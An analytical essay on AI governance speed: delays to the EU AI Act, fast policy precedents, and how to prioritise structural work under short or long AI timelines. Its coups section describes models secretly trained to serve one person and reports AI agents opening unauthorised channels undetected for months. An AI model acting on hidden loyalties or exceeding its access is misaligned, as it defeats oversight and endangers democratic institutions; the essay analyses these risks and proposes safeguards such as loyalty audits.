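Much of the Act stays relevant despite a 640-fold increase because it regulates uses of AI. A duty to have a person oversee software that rejects job applicants makes just as much sense when the software improves. But the drafters had to catch up on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament added a chapter on them before the bill passed. Those rules began to apply 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fines for breaking them became possible a year later.

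The Act also leaves out much of what worries people with short timelines. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists defence, labour market disruption and power concentration among the subjects the Act doesn't cover. The centre worries that rules that take years to put in place can't govern technology that changes in months. It also worries that the Act came too early and committed the EU to an approach that may not suit future AI.

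### Why the dates slipped

The slowest part of the work came after the vote. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the law, and without one it has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "well documented" means. The standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

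In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the dates, the Parliament and the Council blame these late standards and the member states that were slow to set up their own supervisors and testing arrangements. Drafting the Act faster would probably have prevented neither delay.

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, a Cypriot minister said the package showed that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". Eight months is quick for the EU, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of events compressed into so short a time that the United Nations, the IMF,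 the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the EU all form in less than eight months.

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which let companies plan. But if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will again have to choose between delaying the rules and enforcing unclear ones.

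Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time. If she is right, applying the original rules on schedule would have been a mistake. The dates in the table measure how long the EU took, not whether the rules are any good.

### What the fast cases had in common

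The Center for Retirement Research's *CARES Act 2020* reports that 3.3 million Americans filed for unemployment benefits in one week of March 2020 and 6.6 million in the next. The Senate passed the CARES Act without opposition on 25 March. Two days later, the House passed it and the president signed it. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Into Law the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security* calls it the largest relief bill in American history. Most adults were due $1,200, and the money began reaching bank accounts in April.

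Congress could move that fast partly because it gave the job to the tax agency, which already had most people's incomes on file and had sent out similar payments in 2008. Single people qualified for the full amount if they had earned no more than $75,000 in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). This was quick but crude, because someone who had earned $100,000 in 2019 and lost their job in March got nothing at first. The congressional auditor, GAO, reported that the government had quickly sent 160.4 million payments worth $269.3 billion, of which nearly $1.4 billion had gone to people who had died. That is about half a percent, an error rate many people would accept in an emergency.

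Democracies can sometimes make new rules quickly, as well as pay people quickly. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links this ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment, whereas the Act's first eight bans took almost four years from proposal to application.

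The ban was relatively easy to pass because anybody could see the harm, lawmakers could amend an existing law, and they had to finish the amendment before August anyway. Banning a narrow practice also requires fewer technical standards than making every hiring tool accurate. Officials will still have to decide whether a general image generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the ban has been in force for only a few days, so there is no record of how well they do it.

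Approval of the first American COVID vaccine was a slow step in a fast effort. The 15-day notice rule did not delay the meeting of the drug regulator's advisers, although MacAskill and Moorhouse suspected it had. The regulator (FDA, 2020) published its notice less than 15 days before the meeting on 10 December, explaining that the pandemic made it necessary to meet as soon as possible.

The agency, however, said it needed the time to evaluate the data thoroughly and prepare for a public discussion (The ASCO Post, *FDA Announces Advisory Committee Meeting to Discuss COVID-19 Vaccine Candidate*). The advisers then endorsed the vaccine by 17 votes to 4 (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*). The agency had already dropped the formality, so the remaining work was mostly reading. AI might shorten the reading, but it would do less for the public discussion, which helps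 persuade people that a vaccine is safe.

Most harms from AI will probably look less like a pandemic than these cases do. In the earlier example where AI eliminates 30% of American jobs in three years, about 1.4 million extra people lose their jobs each month, or roughly 320,000 a week. That would be a disaster, but job losses in the worst week of March 2020 were 20 times as high. Statisticians would notice quickly, but politicians could argue for a year or two about whether it was an ordinary recession.

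Without a shock, governments can wait much longer to act. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) notes that industrialists in the age of steam said innovation made safety rules obsolete, and that deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. American juries did not return their first landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young users until 2026, when many of the first children to grow up with social media were already adults.

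A government can arrange some of these advantages in advance by choosing the agency and drafting the law, but the draft may go unused unless an emergency occurs.

### Chances to correct a mistake

Democracies can correct a bad policy because voters can replace the people who made it. With an election every four years, a 20-year transition to advanced AI includes five elections. A three-year transition includes at most one, and if it starts at a random point in the cycle, it has a one-in-four chance of including none.

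Even this is too generous, because voters need time to see what a policy does before they can judge it, and a new government needs time to change it. If each takes a year, an election is useful only if it falls after the first year of the transition and before the last. The slow transition leaves 18 years in between, enough for four or five elections. The fast one leaves a single year, so the chance of a useful election falls to one in four.

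Other arrangements allow faster correction. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so even a three-year transition would include at least one vote. A parliament can usually remove a prime minister at any time, and courts can act between elections. But a new majority can take years to change the rules. European voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, just before the EU published the AI Act, and that Parliament took until June 2026 to approve the amendment. Few people had voted on the basis of AI standards, and an election that covers hundreds of policies is an imprecise way to correct one of them.

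MacAskill and Moorhouse think that institutions, which usually learn by trial and error, will learn too slowly in a compressed decade. The number of elections in that decade supports their view if each error takes years to become apparent. That number matters most when a mistake could take away voters' power to demand a correction.

### Rules that have to come first

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. By advanced AI, they mean systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies' most advanced projects.

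At present any coup needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI can do the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or 77%. These numbers are invented, and real officers influence one another, but the example shows why replacing people could matter even if those who remain are no more willing to join a coup.

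Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. First, a president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the president, which might look like ordinary discipline until the first illegal order. Second, the loyalty could be secret. Somebody at a company could train a model to behave normally while serving one person's interests, and if the army and the ministries all used that model, the plotter would have agents in all of them. Third, a few insiders could have exclusive access to far better AI than everyone else and use it to plan, persuade and hack before anybody can defend against them.

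Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both companies and governments. They argue that AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also argue that governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

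The last of these deals with a weakness that human armies don't have. Soldiers decide largely for themselves whether to obey, but all copies of one model may make the same decision. If a supplier's model has a 50% chance of refusing to take part in a coup, an army that relies on it has a 50% chance of being stopped. If the army needs models from three such suppliers to work together, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one refuses is 87.5%. The protection would be weaker if the suppliers trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

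The safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing powerful AI with more parties makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to misuse it in other ways. A military system that refuses illegal orders has to recognise them, even in a crisis where two people may both claim to be the lawful president. The audits may also fail. Torreggiani and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident opened unauthorised channels in May 2026, but that OpenAI didn't detect their activity until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. A loyalty that a skilled insider had hidden would probably be harder to find.

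Rules restricting an army that won't refuse orders are useless if they come after a leader has that army, because by then they need the leader's consent. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to control. It is a weaker reason to wait here than it was with cars, because people can already describe this harm.

At the AI Act's pace, a ban proposed in December 2026 would apply in late 2030, and detailed duties would follow in 2033. If AI of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe arrives within three years, both would be too late. A company can change its own policy in weeks, and a defence ministry can rewrite its purchasing terms in months. But the people who can make those changes include the most likely plotters, who could reverse them just as quickly. A legislature would do better to write the conditions into a law that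 has to pass anyway, as the EU did with its ban on sexual images. The United States Congress, for example, passes a defence policy law every year.

### Four responses in 2026

Public opinion has moved ahead of the law. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The result contradicts a common excuse for inaction, that voters don't care. But the question didn't measure what people would give up to slow AI down. So far, public opinion has had little effect on federal law, and the bill to ban superintelligence remains unlikely to pass.

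The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded at the end of November with a proposal for international principles. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, and allow independent checks. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham wanted such principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact could be agreed within a year or so if other governments are willing, but it has not changed any rules yet. Waiting for it may also delay the domestic law, which a British government with a majority could pass without other countries' agreement.

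The United States National Hurricane Center, which began using AI models in June 2025, has moved faster and achieved more. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that, through early September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. The center didn't need a new law or a new purpose to use the model, and its forecasters still issue the official forecast. They learn within days whether a prediction was right. Few public bodies get such quick and clear feedback. An employment ministry that tries an AI tool for retraining workers may wait years to find out whether it helped.

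arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, also acted quickly. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, after AI had helped to double monthly submissions in two years. It called the limit a stopgap. Submissions then rose anyway, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, as *Times Higher Education* reported.

The cap may not have failed as badly as that sounds. October has an extra day, so the number of papers per day rose by only about 1%, compared with the roughly 3% a month that doubling in two years implies. One month is far too little to tell whether the cap caused the slower growth. The cap also doesn't affect the many people who submit only one or two papers, however much AI helped them. arXiv's moderators had complained mainly of "thin papers of narrow scope", and submission counts don't show whether they are seeing fewer of those.

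## Where extra effort counts most under short and long timelines

If capable AI arrives soon, institutions have less time to prepare and are more likely to fail, but reformers also have less time to help them. Whether short timelines are a reason to work more on structural risks depends on leverage, which is how much good a given amount of effort does if a particular timeline is correct.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare the leverage of three timelines, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, by 2035, or by 2045. They don't estimate how likely each date is, so anyone using their results to choose a project has to add their own forecast.

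### Two ways to improve the future

Let *p* be the chance that people avoid an AI takeover, and *v* the value of the future if they do. On this scale, a future after a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *v*, and people can raise either number:

- Work against takeover gains (change in *p*) × *v*.
- Structural work, such as preventing coups or helping society reason well, gains *p* × (change in *v*).

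Suppose *p* is 60% and *v* is 0.5. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the expected value, and raising *v* by 0.01 adds 0.006. Some projects do both. For these, the newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula that amounts to

gain = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v*₀ + *p*₁(*v*₁ − *v*₀),

where 0 marks the values without the project and 1 the values with it.

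Success on either problem is worth more when people also succeed on the other. Preventing misaligned AI from taking over achieves little if a dictator then controls the future, and vice versa.

### Why longer timelines favour structural work

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, and that structural work probably does if automation is more than ten years away.

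They think people are more likely to avoid takeover on longer timelines, because takeoff will probably be slower and safety researchers will have had more time. In an earlier invented example, the chance of takeover was 40% on a shorter timeline and 10% on a longer one. The same improvement in *v* is then worth 50% more on the longer timeline, because the chance of avoiding takeover is 90% rather than 60%.

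More time also lets people build resources. The effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. But AI companies are easier to influence now, while the field is small and many safety researchers work in or alongside it. If governments or Chinese companies lead AI development in 2045, the same people may have little influence. MacAskill and Taylor aren't sure whether effort can raise *v* more on long timelines or short ones, so their advice on structural work depends mainly on *p*.

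They think shorter timelines leave more takeover risk to remove and fewer people working on it. Researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the near end of the two-to-ten-year range. Funders should focus closer to 2035, because new projects could hardly use tens of billions of dollars by 2027. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of AIs to do research, which are much easier to add than human researchers.

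This advice conflicts with the argument that short timelines are a reason to work on structural risks. On this view, someone who becomes convinced that full automation is three years away has a reason to move towards preventing takeover, even if structural failure has also become more likely.

### The case of coups

Coups are a hard test for this conclusion. If the United States gains a decisive lead in AI, large enough to dominate every other country, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at roughly 22% on the 2027 timeline, 10% on the 2035 one and 7% on the 2045 one. Taylor also gives rough chances that the United States or China gains such a lead, and puts the risk of extreme power concentration at about 50% if China does. Extreme power concentration here means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Multiplying these figures gives the following:

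| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of a US coup if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Risk through the US | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Risk through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total risk | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

Taylor estimates that short AI timelines make extreme power concentration much more likely to happen in the United States, but not much more likely overall.

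That matters a lot to someone working on American safeguards. Suppose their work would remove a tenth of the American risk on either timeline. That is 1.87 percentage points on the 2027 timeline and 0.55 on the 2035 one. Even if the chance of takeover is 40% on the 2027 timeline and zero on the 2035 one, the work does twice as much good on the 2027 timeline. It would do more good on the 2035 timeline only if the extra eight years let people remove more than twice as large a share of the risk.

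They might, since few people have tried yet and eight years is long enough to pass laws. But it isn't obvious, and MacAskill and Taylor don't claim to know. So their general advice to plan structural work around long timelines is least convincing for a coup in the United States, which is also among the structural risks that depend most on speed.

### Reworking an estimate

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *v* for all three dates, because the value of preventing takeover depends on it. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that several kinds of failure would rule out such a future. Each row of Taylor's estimate assumes that people have avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above.

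| Taylor's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| They avoid other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with people who have other values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 |

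The last figure should replace the 0.14 that Forethought gives for 2045, because the listed factors don't multiply to 0.14. With this correction, Taylor's 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93% more, and 2035 still comes first.

MacAskill's figures are much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, mainly because he thinks good enough values are rarer, but he also ranks 2035 first. Taylor's estimate implies that someone working against takeover should plan for 2027 if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more on that timeline than on the 2035 one. MacAskill's estimate puts that threshold at 54%.

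MacAskill and Taylor say the 2027 future is worth less mainly because of power concentration. But the first row of Taylor's table makes the 2035 future only 5% better than the 2027 one. Most of 2035's advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection, whose numbers Taylor calls "illegible guesses". If the 65% in the third row were 50%, 2035's advantage would almost disappear.

MacAskill and Taylor warn about this themselves. They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, because short ones seem so chaotic, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise "on a different day", could easily have put short timelines first. They think the important point is that *v* needs to be considered at all.

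Their measure of value also leaves out much of what worries people about structural failure. If ten million people lose their jobs and spend five years in poverty, *v* barely changes unless this also affects who holds power or what people value centuries later. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would need a different estimate and might rank the timelines differently.

### Reasons to act as though time is short

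Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines. *Timelines to what?* (2026), by Trevor Levin of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, condenses Greenblatt's reasons to two. The first is that short timelines are more neglected, since many more people, including world leaders, will probably work on the problem if AI takes longer. The second is that people can aim their work better under short timelines, because they have a better idea of which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

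Levin adds that the arrival of capable AI isn't a deadline, because people will make some of the most important decisions afterwards. Greenblatt's forecast gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but he expects 40% of the importance of decisions to fall after 2036. Levin multiplies these shares by rough guesses about leverage:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
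|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year through 2036. Going by the second column, they would score 60 without the degree and 63 with it (1.4 × 45), so they should study. After adjusting for leverage, they would score 87 without it and 60 with it, so they should start work at once.

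The answer changes if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following years. Levin uses a multiplier of 3, which he took from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. He says his multipliers may be "totally wrong".

The multipliers may also be wrong for structural work. If MacAskill and Taylor are right about such work, the multipliers should rise over time. Reversing them, so that work before 2029 counts for a third and work after 2036 counts triple, cuts the share before 2029 from 44% to 3%. So people with the same AI timelines can still disagree about what to do this year.

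In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists reasons to focus on short timelines and reasons to focus on long ones. Like Greenblatt, he argues that short timelines are more neglected and more predictable. He adds option value, because people who prepare for early AI can change plans if it comes late, but can't recover the lost years if they make the opposite mistake.

There are also reasons to focus on long timelines. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. Those who think the Trump administration won't listen to them may prefer to plan for its successors. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, also has to happen in sequence.

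Two of Delaney's reasons support focusing on different timelines, depending on how dangerous AI is. If people will probably be fine, most of the danger may be concentrated in unusually short timelines, so help is needed there. If disaster is likely, short timelines may be hopeless, and effort does more good where there is still a reasonable chance of success. For example, if a project raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a tenth, a 50% chance rises by 2.4 percentage points, while a 10% or 90% chance rises by less than one.

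Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a little stronger. He suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, that would be around early 2029. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and thinks people at leading AI companies should plan for earlier dates than high-school students, even if they all share the same forecast.

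### Planning for a wide range of dates

Option value is a weaker reason to postpone work that takes many years. Suppose a reform takes eight years and AI will arrive in either three years or ten. Reformers who start now will miss the earlier date but finish two years before the later one. If they spend the first three years on emergency measures before starting the reform, they will finish in year 11, too late even for the later date.

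In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommended "broad timelines", meaning that people should spread their expectations over many years and plan for the whole range. He defines transformative AI as AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of science. His median forecast for it is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

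Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, and he thinks governments give too little weight to the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. But he objects to advising everyone to choose projects that pay off within a year or two. For example, starting a European alternative to the leading American AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

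A late payoff also reduces a project's value less than people tend to assume. Ord reckons that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On a shorter forecast it would keep less, perhaps half. Even so, someone whose best long project is three times as valuable as their best short one should probably choose the long one, unless the short one is much more neglected.

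Well before the recent forecasts, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considered "serial depth", the number of steps that have to follow one another, and "nearsightedness", people's difficulty in seeing distant problems clearly. A project with many sequential steps should start early, while one that depends on details nobody can see yet may be better left until later.

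His solution is for people to specialise. Some would prepare for AI next year and others for AI after 2040, so the group would be ready for both. This takes some coordination, because people who each make the same sensible choice on their own may all prepare for the same date.

### Which structural tasks pay off in time

A commenter on Delaney's post suggested comparing specific projects across timelines to find the ones worth doing under any of them. Structural tasks can similarly be sorted by how long they take to help. The times below are rough judgements based on how long comparable changes have taken.

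| Time to pay off | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weeks to a year | AI companies check their models for secret loyalties; governments let officials use the best models; defence ministries change the terms on which they buy AI |
| One to three years | Legislators add limits on military AI to a bill that has to pass anyway; agencies raise pay for technical experts; a labour ministry builds a system to pay people with no work history |
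| Three to eight years | A legislature passes a broad AI law with technical standards; countries negotiate a treaty; a government replaces lost taxes on wages |
| More than eight years | Researchers build up a new field; candidates for state office rise to national office; a country spreads the ownership of capital widely |

If automated AI research is three years away, tasks that take less than a year are still worth doing. 80,000 Hours thinks audits for hidden loyalties and better security inside AI companies are fairly tractable. It knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, so one more capable person could make a noticeable difference. But it also warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and thinks most people should keep the risk of power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly.

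A company can also decide quickly how its models should behave in a constitutional crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the question of what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Lawyers and engineers could write a policy in months, including how sure the AI must be before it refuses, and the company could train its next model to follow it.

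Some opportunities disappear when AI research is automated. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They could do this only while the companies still need them. A short timeline makes organising such a union more urgent, and it could be useful within a year.

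Research can be quick too. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* lists follow-up projects to the original paper and estimates that a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. But the research helps only when somebody acts on it, which may take much longer.

Safeguards that are quick to adopt may not last, though. 80,000 Hours worries that people seeking power would drop any that got in their way, so a company's policy is most useful as protection while legislators work on a law.

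Slow reforms often contain a part that can be finished early. Rewriting unemployment insurance might take eight years, but a labour ministry could build and test a payment system in two. If AI displaced workers in three years, legislators could probably agree on emergency payments as quickly as Congress did in March 2020, but they couldn't build a payment system that fast. Someone with a short timeline should therefore work on the payment system before the permanent eligibility rules. The system would also be useful in an ordinary recession, so the work wouldn't be wasted if the forecast were wrong.

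Treaties and new taxes are harder to divide into useful parts. A half-negotiated treaty may protect nobody, although negotiators can agree on inspections or a crisis hotline first. Under a three-year timeline, one more person drafting a comprehensive treaty will probably achieve very little before AI research is automated. That person would do more good by working on a limited agreement that could take effect within a year or two.

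Levin's weights strongly favour the near term, but they still place about 32% of the adjusted importance in 2033 or later. A six-year reform that began in January 2027 would be ready in time for that share. That justifies some people starting slow work now, particularly on tasks they can't speed up later, such as training a generation of officials or building an AI safety community in China.
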